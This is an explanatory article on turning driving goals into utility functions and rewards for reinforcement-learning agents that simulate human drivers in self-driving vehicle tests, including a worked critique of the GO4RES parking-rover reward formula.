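# Utility functions as rewards for reinforcement-learning agents that simulate human drivers

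## Simulated human drivers and how reinforcement learning trains them

A simulated driver is a software agent that controls a car in a driving simulation in place of a human driver. Developers of self-driving vehicles use these agents in virtual tests, where the self-driving software controls the vehicle under test and simulated drivers control the cars around it. Some simulated drivers follow a fixed formula, some copy recorded traffic, and others learn by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions, receives a numerical score called the reward, and gradually changes its behaviour to increase that score. Whoever writes the reward therefore determines, intentionally or not, how the simulated driver behaves.

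Virtual testing is cheap and fast, and it keeps unproven software off public roads. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert et al., 2023) lists statistical safety validation among the most promising uses of virtual testing. In this kind of validation, developers run the same software through many randomised drives in realistic traffic and estimate how often something goes wrong. Developers also train the vehicle's own planning software against simulated traffic. Other tests recreate a single dangerous encounter. *A Driver-Vehicle Model for ADS Scenario-Based Testing* (Queiroz, Sharma et al., 2024) draws on a US government catalogue of pre-crash scenarios, which includes the cut-in, where a car moves into the lane just ahead of the vehicle under test.

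Regulators are now interested in how credible such tests are. UN News (2026) reported that new international rules require manufacturers to ensure that their test environments, including virtual tools, meet strict credibility criteria. According to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*, the International Organization for Standardization published a common method in November 2026 for showing that virtual test results are trustworthy.

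### Why the other cars have to react

The simplest way to simulate traffic is to replay the logged positions of every car around a real test vehicle. No other method is closer to real driving as long as the vehicle under test does exactly what the recorded vehicle did. If it slows earlier or picks another lane, the replayed cars still follow their recorded paths, even when those paths run through it.

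Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AETHER*, ran four driving programs through reconstructed real scenes, once with replayed cars and once with cars that kept to their recorded routes but braked for obstacles. With replay, 39 to 47 per cent of drives ended in a collision, depending on the program. Over 656 paired drives, collisions that were not the fault of the vehicle under test fell from 195 with replay to 9 with reactive traffic. Almost all of the 195 were rear-end collisions, and only 6 per cent followed hard braking by the vehicle under test. Collisions that were its fault did not change significantly (113 and 139), and the four programs kept the same ranking. Replay therefore mainly distorted the apparent causes of the collisions. Li and colleagues did not test whether their reactive traffic matches real driving.

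*ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports an even higher collision rate. It gave the vehicle under test a new but physically feasible path in 2,636 scenes, and replayed cars collided with it in 83 per cent of them. It used scenes picked to force a reaction, so the rate does not estimate collisions in everyday traffic. Montali and colleagues conclude more generally that replay greatly exaggerates how aggressive other drivers are, because a replayed car never gives way.

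Replaying recorded traffic still has one advantage for training. *DriveMLP* (2026) describes a driving policy that deliberately learns among replayed cars because its reward measures the distance from a human's recorded drive. If the surrounding cars reacted to the policy, the human's path would no longer be a sensible response. Fixed paths work badly for staging dangerous encounters, however. Queiroz and colleagues could effectively express only four of eighteen pre-crash scenarios with them.

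A rule-based model supplies the missing reaction. The best known is the Intelligent Driver Model, which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, introduced in 2000 to study motorway congestion. It computes a car's acceleration from its speed $v$, the gap $d$ to the car ahead, and the closing speed $\Delta v$ (the car's own speed minus that of the car ahead):

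$$\dot v = a_{\max}\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{\delta}-\left(\frac{d^*}{d}\right)^{2}\right]$$

$$d^* = d_0+\max\left(0,\; vT+\frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{a_{\max}\,b}}\right)$$

The first fraction makes the car accelerate less as it nears its desired speed $v_0$. The second makes it brake when the actual gap is smaller than the desired gap $d^*$. The desired gap consists of a standstill distance $d_0$, a distance that grows with speed at a rate set by the desired time headway $T$, and an extra margin when the car is closing in on the one ahead. The remaining parameters are the maximum acceleration $a_{\max}$, the comfortable braking rate $b$ and an exponent $\delta$, usually 4.

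Typical values are $v_0$ = 30 m/s, $T$ = 1.5 s, $d_0$ = 2 m, $a_{\max}$ = 0.73 m/s² and $b$ = 1.67 m/s². Suppose a car with these values travels at 20 m/s, 50 metres behind another at the same speed. Its desired gap is 32 metres, so it speeds up slightly, at 0.29 m/s². If the car ahead is travelling at 15 m/s instead, the desired gap rises to about 77 metres and the follower brakes at about 1.2 m/s².

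The model is easy to read and quick to compute. The reactive cars in Li and colleagues' experiment used it to brake, and the nuPlan benchmark, presented in *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), includes reactive cars that use it while following the centre of their lane. But the original model covers only a single lane, omits reaction time and errors of judgement, and makes any two cars with the same parameters behave alike. *Twenty-Five Years of the Intelligent Driver Model* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) adds that the model is designed to prevent collisions within the limits of physical braking, which suits a driver-assistance system but makes the model unsuitable for evaluating driving safety. Montali and colleagues also find such cars too accommodating. When Li and colleagues replaced their traffic with a few cars under this model, the collision outcome changed in about half of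 the drives and one program's score rose from 0.44 to 0.59. The replacement also changed the density of traffic, so the driver model may account for only part of these changes.

A third option is imitation, in which a neural network learns from recorded traffic to predict what each car will do next, and the simulator carries out the predictions. Zhang and colleagues tested six such models. With replay, surrounding cars caused 0.98 collisions per scene with the vehicle under test; with SMART, a model that generates movement in small successive pieces, they caused 0.14. When SMART also controlled the vehicle under test, the figure fell to 0.0125, partly because a model that moves both cars can coordinate them. Zhang and colleagues attribute the rest of the difference to learning by fitting recorded traffic, which prepares a model poorly for behaviour outside the record. Queiroz and colleagues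 also object that mistakes and near-crashes are rare in traffic data, and so rare in what a model learns from it.

Reinforcement learning lets the agent practice in situations that nobody recorded, including those its own errors create. In principle, it can also produce types of drivers who are rarely recorded. Some researchers combine it with imitation so that the agent still drives like a human. However, someone has to specify in numbers what the driver should care about.

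### A car joining a motorway

A simulated driver on a slip road, for example, has to join a lane of moving traffic. Once a second, the agent receives the state, $s_t$: its own speed, the length of slip road left, and the positions and speeds of the nearby cars. Agents, like people, often observe only part of the state. The agent then chooses an action, $a_t$, such as accelerating, braking or steering into a gap. Its policy, $\pi$, gives the probability of each action in each state. The simulator then moves all the cars forward, and the reward function gives the step a number, $R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$.

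One step's reward says little about a merge, since accelerating hard may look fine until the gap closes. The quantity to maximise is the return, the sum of rewards over the whole drive. Designers usually multiply later rewards by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. For a drive of $N$ steps, the expected discounted return of a policy is

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^{t}\,R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\right]$$

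where $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ denotes the average over the drives that the policy produces, given that traffic and the agent's own choices vary. With $\gamma = 1$ this becomes the plain sum that Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, use. Many learning algorithms, they note, roughly alternate between two steps: estimate how well the current policy scores from the drives it has produced, then alter the policy so that it scores better. After enough failed and successful merges, the agent favours the actions that led to high returns.

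The discount factor, $\gamma$, affects how patient the simulated driver is. Suppose the reward is +10 for joining the motorway, −100 for a crash and zero otherwise. One policy takes the first gap, three steps in, and crashes 2 per cent of the time. Another waits for a safe gap, eight steps in, and never crashes. Without discounting, the hasty policy has an expected return of 7.8 and the patient one 10. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the figures are about 5.7 and 4.3, so the agent learns to be hasty although the rewards are the same. The effect of $\gamma$ also depends on the length of a step. If these steps last one second, an agent that makes ten decisions a second needs a $\gamma$ of about 0.99 to be equally patient.

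### Three meanings of "utility"

The literature on rewards uses the word "utility" for three different things. Software engineers use it to mean a score for how well a system meets one of its goals. *GO4RES* (Chan, Zilberman and Cheng, 2026) writes this score as $u = f(v)$, where $v$ here is the measured state of the system and $u$ lies between 0 and 1. It attaches these functions to the lowest goals in a goal model, a tree that breaks a broad objective into measurable parts. If the goal is to keep at least 1.5 seconds behind the car ahead, a simple utility function would give 1 for a headway of 1.5 seconds or more and 0.8 for a headway of 1.2 seconds.

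In decision theory, a utility function represents a person's preferences by assigning higher numbers to what the person prefers. When outcomes are uncertain, the person prefers the option with the higher expected utility. The 0.8 above comes from a formula an engineer chose and isn't meant to represent a driver's preferences, so a driver would not necessarily be 80% satisfied at 1.2 seconds.

Knox and colleagues use "utility function" for a measure of an entire trajectory, from the start of a drive to its end, which is called the return in reinforcement learning. "Utility" can also mean the score of a single goal. A designer may combine these scores into a reward at every step, and the agent then maximises the discounted sum of the rewards. From here on, "utility" means the score of a single goal, between 0 and 1, and "return" means the total for the drive.

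### Measuring a driving style

Words such as "impatient" or "cautious" can be used in a reward, or in a test of the trained driver, only if they correspond to something a simulator can record. Speed is the simplest measure, but it is hard to interpret without the speed limit and the surrounding traffic. For example, 25 m/s is slow on an empty motorway but reckless on a slip road that ends in 40 metres.

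Time headway is the gap to the car ahead divided by the follower's speed. The car in the earlier example, 50 metres back at 20 m/s, has a headway of 2.5 seconds. Headway describes how closely a driver usually follows. In a sensitivity analysis that Zhou and colleagues review, the headway parameter $T$ explained most of the variation in the Intelligent Driver Model's performance.

Time to collision divides the same gap by the closing speed to give the time until impact if neither car changes speed. At a closing speed of 5 m/s, the 50-metre gap closes in 10 seconds. Zhang and colleagues treat anything below half a second as risky when they assess encounters between replayed traffic and a deviating vehicle. Headway and time to collision can disagree. A tailgater five metres behind a car at the same speed has a dangerously short headway but no finite time to collision, because the gap is not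 shrinking.

Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, in metres per second cubed. A driver at steady speed who brakes and reaches a deceleration of 3 m/s² in half a second produces an average jerk of 6 m/s³ in magnitude, compared with 1.5 m/s³ if reaching it takes two seconds. Passengers feel the difference, and Montali and colleagues mention speed and jerk as features that can capture comfort.

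Yielding is harder to identify because it involves another road user. *Social Interaction-Aware Dynamical Models and Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (Crosato, Tian and colleagues, 2023) defines interactive behaviour as behaviour that would have been different without a space-sharing conflict, in which two road users appear to be heading for the same space at the same time. A driver who slows before a merge point may be yielding or may simply be slow. In a simulator, a tester can check by rerunning the scene without the other car, which is impossible on a real road. The tester can then measure willingness to yield as the share of conflicts in which the driver lets the other go first.

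### When the safest driver is the wrong one

Rewards for self-driving vehicles usually aim at good driving. Designers may weigh comfort against progress differently, but none of them wants more collisions. A tester, however, may need a simulated driver who pulls out too early or notices brake lights late. According to the documentation for GeoScenario's *SDV Model*, the simulated driver that Queiroz and colleagues built, the goals of the test define the driver's behaviour, and the tester can configure several human driving styles.

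The simulated drivers' style considerably affects test results. In *Apollo World* (2026), a simulation system with adjustable traffic, the vehicle under test had a collision rate in dense scenes of 2.1 per cent with the surrounding drivers on the most conservative setting, 3.8 per cent on the default and 15.6 per cent on the most aggressive. A developer who tested only among conservative drivers, who yield more often, would overestimate the vehicle's safety.

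Impatience is easy to express in a reward: the designer sets a larger penalty for lost time and a smaller one for short gaps. Inattention is much harder to express this way, because a distracted driver sees danger late but doesn't want to crash any more than other drivers do. An agent that observes every car instantly and loses reward for crashing will learn to use what it observes, however the designer adjusts the penalty. Changing the agent's observations rather than its reward may solve this problem. Li and colleagues do this with simulated pedestrians, who perceive vehicles only after a reaction time.

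The designer also cannot simply reward simulated drivers for causing trouble. A driver who rams the vehicle under test whatever it does is as unresponsive as replayed traffic, and the tester learns little from a crash that no software could have avoided. Montali and colleagues define realism as matching the full distribution of human behaviour, which includes bad drivers as often as they occur in real traffic. That standard suits an estimate of how often the vehicle will crash in service. To test how the vehicle handles a single bad merge, a tester can put an impatient driver in every run, provided that a real person might drive that way.

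## From a driving objective to measurable goals and utility functions

A tester who wants to simulate an impatient driver on a slip road starts with a phrase, such as "merge quickly but don't crash", and has to turn it into numbers that a simulator can compute at every step. In goal-oriented requirements engineering, software engineers split a system's purpose into narrower goals until they can check each one. Scoring each narrow goal with a utility function comes from research on software that monitors and adjusts itself.

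### Splitting a goal until something can measure it

KAOS is a popular method of this kind. It began in 1990 as a cooperation between the universities of Oregon and Louvain, according to *A KAOS Tutorial* (2007) by Respect-IT, a company that grew out of the Louvain group. The analyst collects goals from the people who will use the system, then finds broader goals by asking why they want each one and narrower goals by asking how to attain it. In the tutorial's example of a lift, taking each passenger "eventually" to the right floor is a sensible business goal, but nobody can test "eventually". The narrower goal is that the first lift passing in the right direction stops at the passenger's floor unless it is full, and the analyst still has to define "full".

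To satisfy a parent goal, a system must satisfy every subgoal in an AND refinement but only one in an OR refinement. Ramirez (2013), in *Applying Evolutionary Computation Techniques to Address Environmental Uncertainty in Dynamically Adaptive Systems*, illustrates both with a network that copies data between servers. To keep data available, the network must stay within its budget and hold as many copies as there are servers. To limit the data at risk, it can send copies either synchronously or asynchronously.

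For a driver joining a motorway, a small goal model might look like this:

- Merge onto the motorway (AND)
  - Reach the motorway lane before the slip road ends (OR)
    - Enter ahead of the nearest car
    - Enter behind the nearest car
  - Avoid collisions
  - Merge in an acceptable manner (AND)
    - Match the motorway's speed
    - Keep a gap to the car ahead
    - Change acceleration gently

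Reaching the lane is a functional goal because it states what the driver must do, while speed, gap and smoothness are non-functional goals because they concern how the driver does it. Avoiding collisions is harder to classify. Chan and colleagues treat it as a functional goal for a small rover that learns to park, but they give driving as safely as possible as an example of a non-functional goal.

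The OR refinement leaves part of the driver's character open. If the designer deletes "enter behind the nearest car", the modelled driver always pushes in front. Two goals can also conflict, which in KAOS means that the system can reach a state where it cannot satisfy both. On a short slip road beside dense traffic, for example, it may be impossible to match the motorway's speed and keep a long gap. Respect-IT advises finding such conflicts as early as possible. According to the tutorial, a KAOS model is strictly a graph, because one goal can serve several parents. Keeping a gap serves both safety and comfort, so a designer who lists it under both may count it twice in the reward.

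In KAOS, an analyst stops splitting a goal once a single agent, meaning any person or component that can act, is responsible for it. The goal is a requirement if that agent is part of the software, and an expectation if the agent belongs to the surroundings. "The car behind makes room" is an expectation, because the simulated driver cannot bring it about alone. Chan and colleagues instead stop at a goal that a component can measure, and assign the goal to that component. For example, the rover's satellite positioning unit measures how far the rover is from the centre of the parking space. The unit only supplies this measurement, and the learning agent has to achieve the goal.

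### From yes or no to degrees of satisfaction

Some goals, such as avoiding contact with another car, are either met or not. Others, such as driving smoothly, depend on preferences, and a system can only meet them to some degree. Requirements engineers call this "satisficing" a goal, and utility functions let them express that degree as a number.

In *Utility Functions in Autonomic Systems* (2004), Walsh, Tesauro and colleagues used utility functions to run a small data centre at IBM. An autonomic system manages itself under broad guidance from people. Walsh and colleagues argued that a system with plain goals stops improving once it reaches any acceptable state, whereas a utility function lets it look for the best state within reach. They expected utilities to be measured in money in most cases. The range from 0 to 1 is a convention of the later work on goal models.

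Walsh and colleagues divided three servers between a simulated trading website and a batch of background work. The website's utility followed an S-shaped curve, close to 1,000 for fast responses and falling steeply around 30 milliseconds. The system gave the website more servers when demand rose. At the highest peak, however, even three servers could not make responses fast enough to raise the utility above zero, so the system gave all of them to the background work. Walsh and colleagues then moved the middle of the curve to 40 milliseconds, without changing the hardware or software. The website now needed fewer servers to reach a high utility, and at the next peak three servers were enough to raise its utility above zero.

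Writing such functions by hand is laborious. *Automatic Derivation of Utility Functions for Monitoring Software Requirements* (Ramirez and Cheng, 2011) automates the work with a tool called Athena, which Ramirez describes in detail. The engineer writes each KAOS goal in a fixed grammar consisting of a keyword such as "maintain" or "achieve", a property, a comparison and a limit. For a driver, this could be "maintain headway of at least 1.5 seconds". The engineer also supplies a table of which sensors measure each property and how to calculate it from their readings. Athena works up the goal model from the leaves, choosing a function template for each goal. A goal that must always hold gets a true-or-false function and, where possible, a graded one that can warn that a violation is close. Athena automates only the form of the function. The engineer still chooses the limit and the sensors,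 and in a driving model those choices strongly affect what kind of driver is simulated.

*RELAX* introduced a requirements language of the same name for goals that can slip for a while without harm. An office system that "shall" synchronise someone's devices every 30 minutes would fail its requirement at 31. The relaxed requirement is to synchronise them at intervals "as close as possible to" 30 minutes. The language defines such phrases with fuzzy logic, in which a value can belong to a set to some degree. An interval of 31 minutes belongs almost fully to the set "about 30 minutes". *RELAX* stresses that this degree is not a probability, because the interval is known exactly and the degree measures only how well it fits the description. Similarly, a headway score of 0.7 doesn't mean a 70 per cent chance of being safe.

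The engineer must still decide which goals to relax and by how much. AutoRELAX, another tool Ramirez presents, searches for these settings with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines candidate solutions and keeps the better ones. Each candidate specifies which goals to relax, which phrase to use and how wide the tolerance is. The search favours candidates that relax few goals but also spare the system from reconfiguring itself over minor disturbances. That is a reasonable way to judge tolerances for a data network, but it would be a poor one for a simulated driver, whose tolerance for short gaps should match that of the person it represents, whether or not it makes the traffic run better.

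Langford's *MoDALAS* applies goal models to systems with learned components and evaluates the models while the system runs. In a later version of the framework, a rover's tyre-pressure goal scores 1 at 221 kilopascals and falls linearly to 0 at 207 and 235, so a tyre at 214 scores 0.5. The parent goal, braking power, depends on both tyre pressure and friction, so it takes the lower of their two scores. If the model indicates that the rover's camera software has become less reliable, the rover slows down and keeps farther from objects. If the software has become unusable, the rover stops.

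Athena and MoDALAS use the scores to monitor how well a system is doing, while Chan and colleagues use them to train an agent. A function that stays at zero over most of its range can still flag a problem at the right moment during monitoring, but an agent trained on it may get no signal in that range to distinguish a bad drive from a slightly better one.

### What each shape gives the agent to improve on

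The measured state $v$ in $u=f(v)$ can contain many measurements, but a leaf goal usually needs only one or two of them. Four common shapes for $f$, written here for a headway of $h$ seconds, are a yes-or-no step, a linear ramp, a smooth S-shaped curve and a triangle:

$$u_{\text{step}}(h)=\begin{cases}1 & h\ge 1.5\\ 0 & h<1.5\end{cases}\qquad u_{\text{ramp}}(h)=\min\left(1,\max\left(0,\frac{h-0.5}{1.5-0.5}\right)\right)$$

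$$u_{\text{smooth}}(h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-6(h-1)}}\qquad u_{\text{triangle}}(h)=\max\left(0,\,1-|h-1.5|\right)$$

| Headway | Step | Ramp | Smooth curve | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 s | 0 | 0 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 0.8 s | 0 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| 1.2 s | 0 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| 1.6 s | 1 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| 2.5 s | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |

With a step at a headway of 1.5 seconds, a driver at 1.2 seconds scores no better than one at 0.4. The agent can still learn, because it tries different actions and some may cross the threshold. Suppose its headway is normally distributed around the value it aims for, with a standard deviation of 0.2 seconds. It then exceeds 1.5 seconds about 16 per cent of the time if it aims for 1.3, and half the time if it aims for 1.5, so its average score rises as it aims for a longer headway. An agent that starts out aiming for 0.5 seconds crosses the threshold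 less than once in a million tries, so in practice it has nothing to learn from.

Between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds, the ramp rises by 0.1 for each additional tenth of a second of headway. Outside that range it is flat, like the step, so a driver at 0.4 seconds gains nothing by easing back to 0.5, and a driver at 1.6 has no reason to leave more room.

The smooth curve always rises, but its slope varies widely. An extra tenth of a second of headway adds about 0.15 to the utility in the middle of the curve, 0.02 at a headway of 0.4 seconds and less than 0.0001 at 2.5 seconds. A gain as small as the last is lost among the effects of other goals and of chance. The data centre's abandoned website shows what can happen to a goal stuck at the bottom of such a curve.

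A fuzzy membership function gives the degree to which a value fits a description. For "a headway of about 1.5 seconds or more", the function can be the ramp above. The triangle represents "close to 1.5 seconds" and is the only one of the four that lowers the score when the gap grows too long. This is useful for simulating a particular kind of driver rather than a good one. A ramp can make a driver keep at least a certain distance, but only a function with a peak can reward the habit of following at 0.9 seconds and no further back.

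### Two moments on a slip road

The merging driver's goal of reaching the lane needs only a yes-or-no check of whether the car is in that lane. The table below gives utility functions for the other four leaf goals and scores one cautious and one impatient moment. All the numbers are illustrative, not taken from driving data.

| Leaf goal | Utility function | Cautious moment | Impatient moment |
|---|---|---|---|
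| Match the motorway's speed | 0 at 15 m/s, rising evenly to 1 at 30 m/s | 21 m/s: 0.40 | 27 m/s: 0.80 |
| Keep a gap to the car ahead | 0 at 0.5 s, rising evenly to 1 at 1.5 s | 2.0 s: 1.00 | 0.8 s: 0.30 |
| Change acceleration gently | 1 up to 1 m/s³, falling evenly to 0 at 6 m/s³ | 1.5 m/s³: 0.90 | 4 m/s³: 0.40 |
| Avoid collisions | 1 without contact, 0 with contact | no contact: 1 | no contact: 1 |

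The cautious driver is travelling at 21 m/s, 42 metres behind the car ahead, a headway of 2 seconds. Its speed is 6 m/s above the bottom of a 15 m/s range, so it scores 6/15, or 0.40, for speed. Its acceleration rises from 0.5 to 1.25 m/s² over half a second, a jerk of 1.5 m/s³, which scores (6 − 1.5)/5, or 0.90. The impatient driver is travelling at 27 m/s, 21.6 metres behind the car ahead. Its acceleration rises from 1 to 3 m/s² over the same half second, a jerk of 4 m/s³.

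Three of the scores clearly separate the two drivers. The collision score does not, even though the impatient driver is much closer to a collision, because a yes-or-no crash function registers danger only when it is too late to avoid it. Chan and colleagues address this in their parking rover by splitting collision avoidance into two goals. A pressure sensor on the bumper detects contact, and distance sensors give a graded score for staying clear of objects. In the merging example, the headway goal partly serves the same purpose as the distance score.

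### Choices that already describe a driver

Both moments would score differently under a different measure. The headway function depends only on the gap to the car ahead. Suppose the impatient driver has just pulled in 12 metres in front of a car travelling at 30 m/s. That car now has a headway of 0.4 seconds, which the same function would score at 0, but the driver who caused it still gets 0.30. A simulated driver trained with this function has little incentive to avoid cutting in closely, as long as the drivers behind manage to brake.

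Because headway leaves out the closing speed, the impatient driver also scores 0.30 whether the gap is closing fast or not at all. *RELAX* distinguishes a property of the surroundings from the readings used to estimate it. For example, a crew can work out their aircraft's position from its distances to known points. The safety of a gap is such a property, and headway is only one of the readings relevant to it.

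The speed goal has a similar weakness. In the tree, the driver's goal is to match the motorway's speed, but the function compares the car's speed with a fixed 30 m/s. If dense traffic is moving at 21 m/s, a cautious driver who matches it scores only 0.40. The driver can score higher only by going faster than everyone else, so a goal meant to help it blend in encourages impatient driving in a queue. Scoring the difference between the car's speed and that of nearby cars would remove the problem.

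The length of time over which the simulator measures jerk can also change the score. The impatient driver's acceleration rose by 2 m/s² in half a second. If it then stays constant and the simulator averages over two seconds, the measured jerk is 1 m/s³ and the score rises from 0.40 to 1, even though a passenger would feel the same jolt.

The sensors on a real vehicle can be unreliable. Chan and colleagues give one of their rover's distance goals a low weight, 0.3, because fog might degrade the laser readings. A simulator can supply the exact position of every car, so the reward for a simulated driver doesn't need to account for sensor error. But the reward may then depend on things the driver cannot observe. An agent that loses points for crowding a car in its blind spot cannot react to that car, though it may learn to leave more room whenever it changes lanes.

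The thresholds determine when a driver is satisfied. If the score reaches 1 at a gap of 1.5 seconds, the impatient driver at 0.8 seconds can raise it by dropping back. If the designer moves the ramp to run from 0.3 to 0.8 seconds, the same driver already scores 1 and has no reason to change, so the function describes a driver who is content to tailgate. If the ramp runs from 1 to 2 seconds, the driver scores 0 and gains nothing from dropping back until the gap passes 1 second, so a stricter standard can give the drivers who follow most closely less to learn from.

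The normalising range is easier to overlook. Chan and colleagues scale every utility to between 0 and 1 so that a quantity measured in large units doesn't dominate the reward, but the designer still has to choose which measurements count as 0 and 1. If the speed ramp starts at 0 m/s instead of 15, the cautious driver scores 0.70 and the impatient one 0.90, and the difference between them shrinks from 0.40 to 0.20. If speed and headway have equal weight, the extra 6 m/s then offsets a loss of only 0.2 seconds of headway instead of 0.4, as long as the headway stays on its ramp. An agent trained with the wider speed range is therefore less willing to close up for the sake of speed, although the designer still weights the two goals equally.

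## Adding the utilities up into one reward

The merging driver now has a score for each leaf goal, but a reinforcement-learning agent needs a single number at every step. In GO4RES, Chan and colleagues give each type of branch in the goal model a rule for combining the scores below it, so that a program can turn the whole tree into one formula. They demonstrate the method on the rover that learns to park. Putting numbers into the formula shows that one branch of the rover's published reward does the opposite of what they say they want.

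### From the tree to a formula

By default, GO4RES builds a reward for the agent to minimise, and a value of zero at the root means that the rover is doing everything perfectly. Some measurements, such as pressure on the bumper, already fit this because higher values are worse. A greater distance to the nearest object is better, so GO4RES uses the complement of that measurement, $1-u$. An object at a normalised distance of 0.9 gives a value of 0.1. A developer whose learning algorithm maximises reward has to reverse the sign of the final result.

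The program goes through the tree in post-order, processing all of a goal's children before the goal itself. At each leaf it records the cost and the weight on the edge above. At an AND goal it divides each child's weight by the sum of the weights, multiplies each child's cost by the result, and adds up the products. At an OR goal it multiplies each child's cost by its unnormalised weight and takes either the minimum or the maximum, as chosen by the developer.

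The rover's goal model, with the weights in brackets, is as follows:

- Park autonomously (AND)
  - Park in an open space (1, AND)
    - Align with the markings (1)
    - Centre the rover in the space (1)
  - Avoid collisions (3, AND)
    - Keep away from objects (1, OR, minimum)
      - Maximise the distance that the lidar measures to surrounding objects (0.3)
      - Maximise the distance that the radar measures to objects in front (1)
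    - Do not touch obstacles (1)
  - Finish as soon as possible (1)
  - Find a space with enough room for disabled parking (0.5)

The four top-level weights add up to 5.5, so avoiding collisions gets 3/5.5 of the total, or about 55 per cent. Let $a$ be the rover's angle to the markings, $d$ its distance from the centre of the space, $\ell$ and $r$ the distances that the lidar and the radar measure, $b$ the pressure on the bumper, $t$ the time taken and $n$ the number of vehicles near the space, all scaled to between 0 and 1. The published reward is then

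$$C=\frac{1}{5.5}\cdot\frac{a+d}{2}+\frac{3}{5.5}\cdot\frac{\min\big(0.3(1-\ell),\,1(1-r)\big)+b}{2}+\frac{1}{5.5}\,t+\frac{0.5}{5.5}\,n$$

Suppose the rover is at a slight angle ($a$ = 0.2) and some way from the centre ($d$ = 0.4). The lidar detects plenty of room ($\ell$ = 0.9), but the radar detects something close in front ($r$ = 0.1). The rover has not touched anything ($b$ = 0), has used 30 per cent of its time ($t$ = 0.3) and is heading for a moderately crowded space ($n$ = 0.5).

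| Branch | Share of the total | Cost of the branch | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park in an open space | 0.182 | 0.300 | 0.055 |
| Avoid collisions | 0.545 | 0.015 | 0.008 |
| Finish as soon as possible | 0.182 | 0.300 | 0.055 |
| Find a space with enough room | 0.091 | 0.500 | 0.045 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.163 |

When the rover has an object right in front of it, collision avoidance accounts for only 5 per cent of the cost, even though it has more than half the weight.

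### A minimum where the rover needs a maximum

The low figure comes from the OR goal. The lidar's term is 0.3 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.03 and the radar's is 1 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.9. The formula takes the minimum, 0.03, and so discards the radar's warning, even though the developer trusts the radar more than the lidar.

Chan and colleagues explain that they chose the minimum because they want the rover to stay as far as possible from the nearest object that either sensor detects. For distances, that is correct: the smaller of 0.9 and 0.1 is the distance to the nearest object. But GO4RES has already replaced the distances with their complements by the time it applies the minimum, and the complement reverses the order:

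$$1-\min(\ell,r)=\max(1-\ell,\,1-r)$$

The label "MIN" in the diagram fits the distances, but the compiled formula needs a maximum. With a maximum, the OR goal evaluates to 0.9 instead of 0.03, the collision branch evaluates to 0.45, and the total rises from 0.163 to 0.400.

The same reversal affects the meaning of AND and OR. The Goal-oriented Requirement Language (GRL), part of an international standard, scores satisfaction, so higher is better. An AND goal takes the minimum of its children's scores, because it is only as satisfied as its least satisfied child, and an OR goal takes the maximum (Hassine and Hassine, *Towards Satisfaction Analysis of GRL Model Images Using Vision-Enabled LLMs*). For costs, AND needs the maximum and OR the minimum. *Closing the Intent-to-Behavior Gap via Fulfillment Priority Logic* (El Mabsout, Abdelgawad and Mancuso, 2025) builds the reversal into its definitions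 by deriving OR from AND, taking the complements of the inputs and then of the result.

The rover is safe only if both sensors find room, so the goal should have been an AND. The minimum instead correctly implements an OR, which treats the rover as clear of objects if either sensor finds room.

The weights make the problem worse. The lidar's weight of 0.3 is meant to express low trust, but in a minimum, a low weight makes a term smaller and so more likely to be selected. The radar affects the result only when $r$ is greater than $0.7+0.3\ell$, that is, only when it reports plenty of room. If the developer lowered the lidar's weight to 0 to ignore it, the OR goal's cost would always be 0 and the radar would have no effect either. With a maximum, a weight of 0 would remove the lidar, and the radar alone would determine the cost.

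The maximum is not ideal here either. The radar covers only the area in front, so only the lidar may detect an object beside the rover, and the penalty is then at most 0.3. A developer who mistrusts a sensor may still not want to discount its warning when no other sensor gives one.

### How one goal pays for another

A weighted sum does not enforce the AND rule that every subgoal must hold. In *Aggregation functions for decision making*, Marichal (2009) calls a function conjunctive if its result never exceeds the lowest score, so the result can be high only when every score is high. GO4RES computes AND as a weighted average, which lies between the lowest and highest scores, so a good score on one goal can compensate for a bad score on another.

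The earlier example describes an acceptable merge by three goals: speed, gap and smoothness. One driver travels at a steady 30 m/s, less than half a second behind the car ahead, and scores 1 for speed, 0 for the gap and 1 for smoothness. Another travels at 24 m/s with a headway of 1.1 seconds and a jerk of 3 m/s³, and scores 0.6 on all three. The table compares these drivers with the cautious and impatient moments from the same example, weighting the three goals equally.

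| Rule | Tailgating driver (1, 0, 1) | Even driver (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) | Cautious moment (0.4, 1, 0.9) | Impatient moment (0.8, 0.3, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Product | 0 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Only the average ranks the tailgater above the even driver. The product is odd in a different way, because it gives the even driver 0.22 although none of that driver's individual scores is below 0.6. Marichal considers a result below the lowest score unnatural in an overall rating, which is a reason to use the geometric mean if the result should still represent a degree of satisfaction.

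Compensation is sometimes appropriate. An impatient driver gives up some of the gap to gain speed, and a weighted sum can describe that exchange. With the scores above, the impatient moment gets a higher sum than the cautious one when speed has more than 60 per cent of the weight and the other two goals share the rest equally. The plain minimum has no weights to adjust. GRL therefore represents the two relationships separately. Besides AND and OR links, it has contribution links, which add up weighted scores, so an analyst can state that one goal merely helps another. GO4RES uses AND links for both relationships.

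The difference matters most for collisions. Under the published formula, a rover that has parked perfectly in a tenth of the available time but is pressing hard against an obstacle, with both sensors at 0, has a cost of 0.37. This is a better result than the 0.41 for a rover that has touched nothing but has run out of time, far from a moderately crowded space and at the worst possible angle to it.

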